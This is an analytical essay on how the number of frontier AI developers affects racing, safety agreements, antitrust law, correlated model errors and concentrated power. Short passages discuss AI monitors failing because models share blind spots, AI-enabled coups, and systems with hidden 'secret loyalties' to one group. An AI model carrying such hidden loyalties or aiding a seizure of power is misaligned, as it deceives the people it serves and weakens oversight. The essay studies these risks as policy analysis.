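In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range. Two firms that start level each get a payoff of 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But if a firm that is slightly ahead expects its rival to race whatever happens, it gets 0.340 by slowing down for a while and 0.345 by racing at once, so it races. The two firms can therefore be stuck in a race that neither wants, depending on what they believe about each other.

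Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that breaks the agreement can build a lead before its rival reacts. Developers use new models internally before they release them, so a firm may see its rival's progress only after a delay. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formulas to the same example, with a hazard that is constant above the safe level.

| Effective hazard | Can the firms sustain pacing? | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
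|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | – |
| 0.6 | Yes, if each can check on the other quickly | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Yes, if each can check on the other fairly quickly | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Yes | Any |

The delays are in the model's own units of time, so they don't translate into months, but they can still be compared. When the hazard falls by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, the firms have to detect a breach about seven times as fast. Developers that think the danger is moderate would therefore need much better monitoring than those that think it is high.

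Faster safety research also helps, because a firm then gives up less by waiting for it. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two limits from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.1 and 0.2, so pacing becomes possible at much lower levels of danger. More patient firms are also easier to hold to an agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh prove their main results only for two firms and don't extend them to three. They think the results might apply to the United States and China. More firms would probably make pacing harder, since any one of them could start the race and each would have more rivals to watch. But the firms would still share a fear of disaster if a third joined, so their number may matter less here than in the price-setting game.

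### What did developers agree to in 2026?

In June, Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" for slowing or pausing AI development. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company loosely modelled the idea on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It said the leading labs would have to take part and would need a credible way to prove they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he didn't think the call was genuine.

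Three more serious attempts followed. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of AI development. The signatories cannot commit their employers to anything, but a company may find it harder to break a later agreement if many of its own employees have asked for one.

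In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that developers had to slow the pace at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. Companies admit *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who have nearly the same access as employees.
2. Democratic governments and the industry control the pace of AI together.
3. The United States seeks an understanding with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls.

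Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support, which is a much weaker commitment than promising to let evaluators in.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

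| Attempt | Who is committed | To what |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody | – |
| Amodei's September essay | Anthropic | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman's reply | OpenAI, by a public pledge | Embedded evaluators |
| White House accord | Five AI developers and Nvidia | Controls, an auditor and a board committee, voluntarily |

All three frontier developers signed the accord. Amazon, Microsoft, Thinking Machines Lab and every Chinese developer are missing from the list of signatories, though that doesn't prove any of them refused. None of the commitments limits how fast a company may develop AI.

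Embedded evaluators could still be the most useful of these measures. Fudenberg and Koh point out that an evaluator who reports on a company's unreleased models shortens the delay before rivals learn of a breach. Based on their model, this seems to make pacing possible in more cases. Outsiders with access to internal systems could see a secret training run months before a release reveals it. But evaluators can only help this way if the company lets them tell others what they find.

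### Can one developer slow down alone?

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus as suggesting that the company would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports the company's warning that less constrained rivals might improve their models faster. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*.

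On 30 November, five weeks after filing the prospectus, Anthropic said it had slowed down anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described several steps the company had taken by itself. It had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

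Parekh reports that Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting a new frontier model help build the next one. The company's shares rose about 8 per cent on the day of the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't see a six-week delay as a disaster.

Anthropic's legal form may make such delays easier to defend. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore justify giving up some profit for safety more easily than directors of an ordinary company could.

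A unilateral delay is worth more if rivals copy it. Amodei thinks they often do, because companies compete for staff as well as customers. When a safety practice leads recruits to choose Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This "race to the top", as he calls it, requires no agreement, so the condition on the discount factor doesn't apply.

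Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that although Anthropic has the most influence on other developers when it leads, trying to lead also pushes them to develop AI faster. He thinks the race to the top isn't worth this acceleration if even Anthropic's safety standards are too low.

Nobody knows yet whether the other two frontier developers will follow Anthropic in delaying. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's proposals. All four came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so they are weak evidence of how Google will respond.

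Amodei himself no longer relies on voluntary restraint. He argues that one company that ignores a safety standard could endanger the public, and he wants a law that binds every frontier developer. Diario TI lists its five elements:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and regulators can block those that are too dangerous.
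- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, much as large banks admit supervisors.
- A much more capable model may not help to build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work.
- Regulators stop developers from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability until safety has improved to match.

Amodei doesn't suggest figures for the last of these, although those figures would determine how much the law slowed anyone down. Some politicians think the whole approach is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

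A law would largely solve the problem of coordinating many developers inside one country. Whether there were three or ten, they could slow down without trusting one another, because the government would punish any developer that broke the rules.

### Does competition law allow safety agreements?

US law bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price fixing and market division outright, and usually judge other agreements by weighing the harm against the benefits. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

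*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit may stop developers from working together on safety. Felstead considers four dangers: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing the market, and exchanging commercially sensitive information. The table lists several kinds of cooperation he describes and the danger that seems most relevant to each.

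| Cooperation | What developers would do | Most relevant legal danger |
|---|---|---|
| Joint safety tests | Test one another's models or use common tests | Revealing unreleased products |
| Incident sharing | Report accidents and near misses to one another | Revealing sensitive information, though usually not much |
| Pooled computing | Share chips for safety work | Revealing costs and capacity |
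| Common standards | Agree on technical requirements | Shutting out rivals that can't meet them |
| Joint pause | Stop development when a model crosses a danger level | Restricting output |

Competing developers already cooperate on safety to some extent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Its members agreed in 2025 to share safety information, although the public knows little about how the arrangement works. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in a pilot that year.

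A joint pause is much riskier, because developers would be agreeing to give customers fewer or later products. US courts have been unsympathetic to companies that defend such agreements on grounds of safety. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers that paused to fix one specific fault would have a better argument, but few company lawyers would want to be the first to test it in court.

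Felstead wants Congress to create legal protection for safety cooperation, modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing, and wants regulators to explain what they will allow. A 1984 US law shows how such protection might work. It requires courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and it limits damages to the actual harm if the partners have told the government about their project in advance. A similar law for AI safety would help most with joint tests and less with a pause, because a pause is an agreement to do less research.

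Competition authorities have given developers little guidance. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to say which kinds of safety coordination were legal. At the end of that year, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. In July 2024, both agencies had issued a joint statement on AI with the European Commission and the UK's competition authority, but it dealt with the power of large technology companies and gave no guidance on safety agreements.

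EU law exempts some joint research if the partners' combined market share is no more than 25 per cent. The three frontier developers' combined share would almost certainly exceed that. Partners above that limit can still argue that their agreement benefits consumers, but they can't be sure of winning.

Developers have two safer options. A company can slow down by itself, as Anthropic did, because competition law punishes agreements, not individual caution. Or developers can lobby together for a law, which US companies are allowed to do even if the law would reduce competition between them. This may be another reason Amodei's second essay concentrates on legislation.

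### Could a safety agreement hide a cartel?

Companies have misused technical and safety standards before. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. The agreement grew out of meetings where the three companies' engineers developed the technology together, which was legal. AI developers that agreed on a safety standard could similarly use it as an excuse to do no more.

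A standard can also keep competitors out. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to stop a fire-safety association from approving plastic ones. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the largest steel-pipe maker could be liable. The steel companies had argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, so outsiders could not easily tell whether their concern was safety or sales.

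Frontier developers would gain financially from slowing down together. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research in the first half of 2026. If all three had agreed to cut research spending by a quarter, Anthropic would have saved about $2.4 billion and turned its operating loss of $0.69 billion into a profit, assuming it kept its customers. Customers would have waited longer for better models. Regulators can't tell from the higher profits whether such an agreement is a cartel, because a sincere safety agreement would raise profits too.

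Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, criticises Amodei's proposals because he thinks incumbents would get to write the rules for frontier labs and shut others out, according to Freedom Bunker. Another critic, Karpf (2026), agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial pressure is dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially when the proposal comes from the company he considers the winner so far.

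The worry about newcomers seems stronger for an agreement between companies than for the law Amodei describes. His law would apply only to frontier developers, so a start-up could grow for years without the cost of complying. But it would face all the rules as soon as it became a serious competitor, and the incumbents would have had years to influence those rules.

To be harder to abuse, a safety agreement should not cover prices or customers, should accept any developer that meets the standard, and should end any pause when the models pass a test that the companies don't control. An evaluator who works inside several companies should report safety problems without revealing the companies' commercial plans.

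### How long could an agreement leave out Chinese developers?

An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could control how fast frontier AI advances only while they remained ahead. Chinese developers were six to seven months behind in late 2026, so a six-week delay by all three companies would use up about a fifth of their lead if the followers kept up their speed. The followers would probably slow down somewhat, because they learn so much from the leaders' work. Even so, a slowdown of a year or more would probably let some of them catch up.

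The number of parties an agreement needs therefore depends on how long it lasts. If Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai caught up, there would be seven developers at the frontier. In the price-setting game, the discount factor needed to sustain an agreement would rise from 0.67 to 0.86. Impatient developers would have to discover a secret breach within about six weeks, instead of the almost four months that three developers would have.

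Chinese developers also have less reason to join. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind never slows down until it has caught up, and the leader waits for it. US policy aims to stop China from catching up. Amodei wants to keep the export controls on chips and limit Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. A Chinese developer could reasonably see a safety agreement under these restrictions as a commitment to stay behind.

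Verification would be harder as well. Anthropic and OpenAI can both admit the same American evaluators, but China is unlikely to let them work inside DeepSeek, and the US government would probably not welcome Chinese evaluators at OpenAI. The two governments could perhaps count chips and watch large data centres instead, which would reveal how much computing power each side had but not how it was used. So far they have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It could warn one country about an accident in the other, but it wouldn't reveal a secret training run.

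## What are the risks of having very few developers?

With very few developers, one fault can reach most users at once, regulators have little to compare a company's claims with, and a small group of people gains a lot of power. These risks probably grow most when the number falls from two or three to one. Adding developers would prevent fewer shared faults than one might expect, because leading models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes.

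### What happens when everyone relies on the same model?

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The obvious danger is that they all fail together, just as one disease can ruin every farm that has planted the same variety of a crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens.

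In their model, two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own staff's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can use too. Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's staff rank the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 59 per cent of the time. The table shows what a firm can expect to gain, assuming that rankings with more pairs of candidates in the wrong order are less likely.

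| | Rival uses its own staff | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its own staff | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and get 6.17, although they would have got 6.21 if both had relied on their own staff. A good candidate placed too low in one ranking is sometimes placed higher in a second, independent one. When the firms share a ranking, both miss the best candidate 12.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent when they judge separately.

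The loss in this example is less than 1 per cent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large such losses can become in a similar hiring market and concludes that they don't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Lower average quality is therefore a weak reason to worry about monoculture. Better reasons are that some people are rejected by every decision-maker and that rare failures affect everyone.

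*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how many job applicants would get no interviews if 20 employers each interviewed their top quarter. If all the employers used the same model for the same job description, 75 per cent of applicants would get none. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, the figure fell to about 20 per cent, still far above the 0.3 per cent or so (0.75²⁰) expected if the employers' rankings were completely independent.

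Different models make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would give 33 per cent. Models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often, while more accurate models agreed more often even when different companies had made them. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this, because the test would mark two accurate models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

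Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events, and finds correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, averaging them is as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between models' errors is 0.78, three developers' models are equivalent to about 1.17 independent forecasters, and ten are equivalent to only 1.25. Some models may have seen the answers to some questions in training, which could distort the correlations. But the models learn from much of the same internet text and go through similar training with human feedback, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

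This matters for safety because developers increasingly use AI to check AI. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a checker from another company may miss the mistakes it is meant to catch. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate how varied a group of models is.

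More developers would still help with failures that don't come from similar training. If one company's data centre fails, or the company withdraws a model after an accident, customers can switch to another company. If each of three services is unavailable 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three are unavailable at the same time one millionth of the time.

### Can a regulator control a dominant developer?

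A regulator that oversees one dominant company can come to depend on that company for information. Boeing is the only American maker of large passenger jets, and the US aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the regulator about the flight-control software involved in the crashes.

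The Boeing case counts against competition as well as concentration, because a congressional inquiry also blamed Boeing's hurry to compete with a new Airbus model. A company with one close rival can pose both risks, because it rushes to keep up and its national regulator has no other domestic manufacturer to learn from.

When there are several developers, a regulator can compare them. In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer called this *yardstick competition* and showed how a regulator could judge one company's costs by those of similar companies. The same idea works for safety. If a developer says a safeguard would make its model useless, but a rival already sells a good model with that safeguard, the regulator can reject the claim. With only one developer, the regulator would have to rely on the company's own evidence, such as Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude leads.

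Rivals also have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's failures. Independent institutes can do some of this work, but they need access that a dominant company could refuse.

Having very few developers also makes enforcement harder. A regulator can more easily order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model if hospitals, banks and government offices can switch to another developer's model. If they all depend on the dangerous one, switching it off could cause an emergency of its own, and the developer, knowing this, may be less willing to comply.

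Small industries are also better at lobbying. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups organise more easily because each member receives a large share of any gain. Three developers that want a weak rule could more easily share the cost of a campaign than thirty could. However, a regulator that resists this lobbying can examine three companies far more thoroughly than thirty.

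### How could economic power become political power?

Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), which revises their earlier paper, describes a very competitive market. By November 2024, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4, and users could be expected to prefer the top-ranked model's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 55 per cent of the time. Korinek and Vipra worry mainly about what would happen if the market became concentrated after AI had become far more capable. They point out that if AI could do any mental work, the market for models would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled the models would also gain political and social power.

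How serious these risks are depends on how much AI turns out to be worth. Korinek and Vipra cite projections that generative AI could underpin 7 to 10 per cent of the world economy within a decade, or $7 trillion to $10 trillion a year at the economy's current size. They also cite an estimate that AI will add only 0.07 per cent a year to growth, in which case it would matter little who controlled it. Anthropic's revenue in late 2026 was less than 0.1 per cent of the world economy, so most of this economic power lies in the future.

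The most extreme danger is a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives three reasons why a single developer would make a coup easier:

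- It could keep its best systems to itself, because no competitor would force it to sell them.
- It could more easily hide *secret loyalties*, where an AI system seems to serve everyone but actually serves one person or group, because fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them.
- It would probably work closely with the government, so two centres of power would become one.

This argument is speculative, since no AI system can yet replace an army or a civil service. But it shows that preventing misuse can conflict with preventing a concentration of power. OpenAI makes misuse less likely by giving GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers, but this also gives a small group abilities that nobody else can buy. The restriction is probably right for a tool that finds software flaws, but it would be much harder to defend for a system that could help someone control a country.

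### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's voting rules show how few people can control a frontier developer, even one whose shares anyone can buy. Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of stock.

| Class and holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| F: one share, held by a company of seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T: one share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | None |
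| A: the public and others | One vote per share | Yes |
| N: mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E: employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' company, Founder LLC, votes as a majority of its members decides, so Dario Amodei can't control its vote alone. Any four of the seven members can direct 50.1 per cent of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Issuing more shares doesn't weaken this control, because the weight of the Class F share adjusts. If the founders can't reach a majority, their vote generally follows the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews (2026).

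The founders' votes decide only three of the seven board seats. The trust elects the other four directors, and its trustees are supposed to be independent and have no financial interest in the company. This is a check on the founders, but public shareholders can't outvote either group.

Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It protects them from investors who might put profit ahead of safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company also warns of decisions that may conflict with its financial interests. The founders might have found it harder to delay the company's next model by six weeks, for example, if shareholders could remove them.

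Investors object that people with a small stake should not control a company. The co-founders own about 10 per cent of Anthropic. The Council of Institutional Investors opposes unequal voting rights in general and wants one vote for each share, according to its *Responding to Stealth Dual-Class Stock*. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to postpone its listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*.

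Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School doubt that guardians of a company's mission do much good. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes their two earlier examples. In 2021, independent directors at the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's refused to renew its Israeli partner's licence. The company's owner, Unilever, lost billions in market value and then gave the partner permanent rights to sell there, which the directors had tried to prevent. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

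Fried prefers Anthropic's arrangement because, when he and Reiter wrote, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. He expects this threat to keep the trustees moderate. But investors could also use this power when the trust resisted them over safety, which is when the public would need it most. There are only two earlier cases, too few to show how often such guardians succeed.

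The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes back the Class F share and Class A holders would decide the general votes. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would serve staggered three-year terms, which slows a hostile takeover.

Control is similarly concentrated at the other two frontier developers. A non-profit foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, and nearly all of the foundation's own directors sit on that board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold roughly half of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. These rules would mostly concern shareholders if there were thirty leading developers, but with only three, everyone else has a reason to care who the founders and trustees are and what would happen if they changed their minds.

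### Should frontier work move into one project?

Some people want Western governments to merge frontier development into a single project. Their main argument is that one project would have no Western competitor to race against. It could also pool the companies' chips. If three equal developers combined their computing power, and growth in computing and better methods together kept advancing the frontier by a factor of 11.7 a year, pooling would extend their lead by ln 3 / ln 11.7 ≈ 0.45 years, or about five months. They could use that time to work on safety before China caught up.

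Forethought doubts that a merger would increase the American lead. A single American project could provoke China to merge its own developers, and if China also tripled the computing power behind its best model, the five-month gain would disappear. A large government project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to pause when it mattered most.

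Security has a similar trade-off. Suppose spies have a 10 per cent chance each year of stealing the weights from each of three developers. The chance that they succeed at least once in a year is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would attract more determined attacks. Merging the three developers would reduce the risk of theft only if the single project's annual risk stayed below 27 per cent.

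Forethought's best guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate so much power. This judgement depends partly on how likely one thinks AI systems are to escape human control. Forethought puts the risk of disaster from this cause below 10 per cent. People who think the risk is much higher have more reason to accept a powerful monopoly in exchange for less racing between developers. They can also argue that fewer projects are safer because each one is another chance to build an uncontrollable system. That argument is strongest if a single project would also move more slowly, and weakest if it would make as many attempts as several separate projects.

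Less drastic designs might keep some of the benefits. Forethought suggests a central project that only pretrains and tests models, while private companies adapt them and sell access. It also suggests letting separate developers continue but requiring them to get a central body's approval before they train a much more capable model. The second design seems safer for now, because a government could reverse it more easily.

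Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. At recent rates of progress, those models would be about 11 months old. Chinese developers are already less than 11 months behind, so the rule would change little today, though it could stop a leader from pulling away later. But each sale would also give another organisation a possibly dangerous model.

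An international project would prevent one government from controlling the technology alone. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports the idea and describes how it could work. But an international project would still be a single project whose results few outsiders could check. The United States and China would also have to trust each other far more than they do now for both to join.

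### Would many specialised models be safer?

In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) propose spreading AI development much more widely by replacing a few giant models with thousands of specialised ones. Independent "judge" models would rate each specialist for qualities such as accuracy and legality, and a "router" would send each question to the most suitable specialist. For example, a legal question would go to a model trained on recent cases. Several of the researchers work at Martian, which develops such routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

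They argue that specialists are easier to test, because each handles a narrow range of questions, and that fixing one doesn't damage the others. They also cite Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as voters join, provided each is right more often than not and their errors are independent. If five independent judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, their majority is right 94 per cent of the time.

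Capable models make similar mistakes, so they don't meet the theorem's second condition. Suppose the five judges share a blind spot that makes them all wrong in 15 per cent of cases, although each is still right 80 per cent of the time overall. Their majority is then right only 85 per cent of the time, and adding a thousand more judges with the same blind spot would not improve it. The accuracy of a majority of capable models is probably closer to this lower figure.

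The proposal still seems sensible for ordinary uses. It would make customers less dependent on one company. Specialisation would also keep many models below the threshold of danger, because a narrow model that covers contract law but not virology can't help anyone make a virus.

The argument fails for models above the threshold. A router protects only people who use it, and an attacker can download the most dangerous specialist model and run it directly. Combining several narrow models may also recreate abilities that none has alone. More fundamentally, extra models make a system safer only when all of them must fail before harm occurs. If three models each fail independently 5 per cent of the time, all three fail once in 8,000 times. But when one failure is enough to cause harm, as with misuse, each extra model adds to the danger.

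Supporters of open models can reply that wide access also helps defenders, since small software companies could use the same models to find and fix flaws in their own software. This may well be right in cybersecurity, but defensive use of AI is much less likely to work against biological weapons.

### Which harms grow with fewer developers, and which with more?

| Harm | Grows with | Number that matters most |
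|---|---|---|
| One fault or outage hits most users | Fewer developers | Developers whose models people actually use |
| Nobody can check a developer's claims | Fewer developers | Frontier count |
| A small group gains political power | Fewer developers | Frontier count |
| Developers skip tests to stay ahead | More developers, especially the first close rival | Frontier count |
| Safety agreements break down | More developers | Frontier count |
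| Somebody misuses a dangerous model | More developers | Threshold count |
| Spies or criminals steal a model | Probably more developers | Organisations guarding secret weights |

Merging the three frontier developers into one would therefore reduce racing, but other organisations would still hold older dangerous models that could be misused. The public would also lose the rivals that can check the leader. Encouraging dozens of developers to build models half a year behind the frontier would put dangerous models in more hands without taking much power from the companies at the top.
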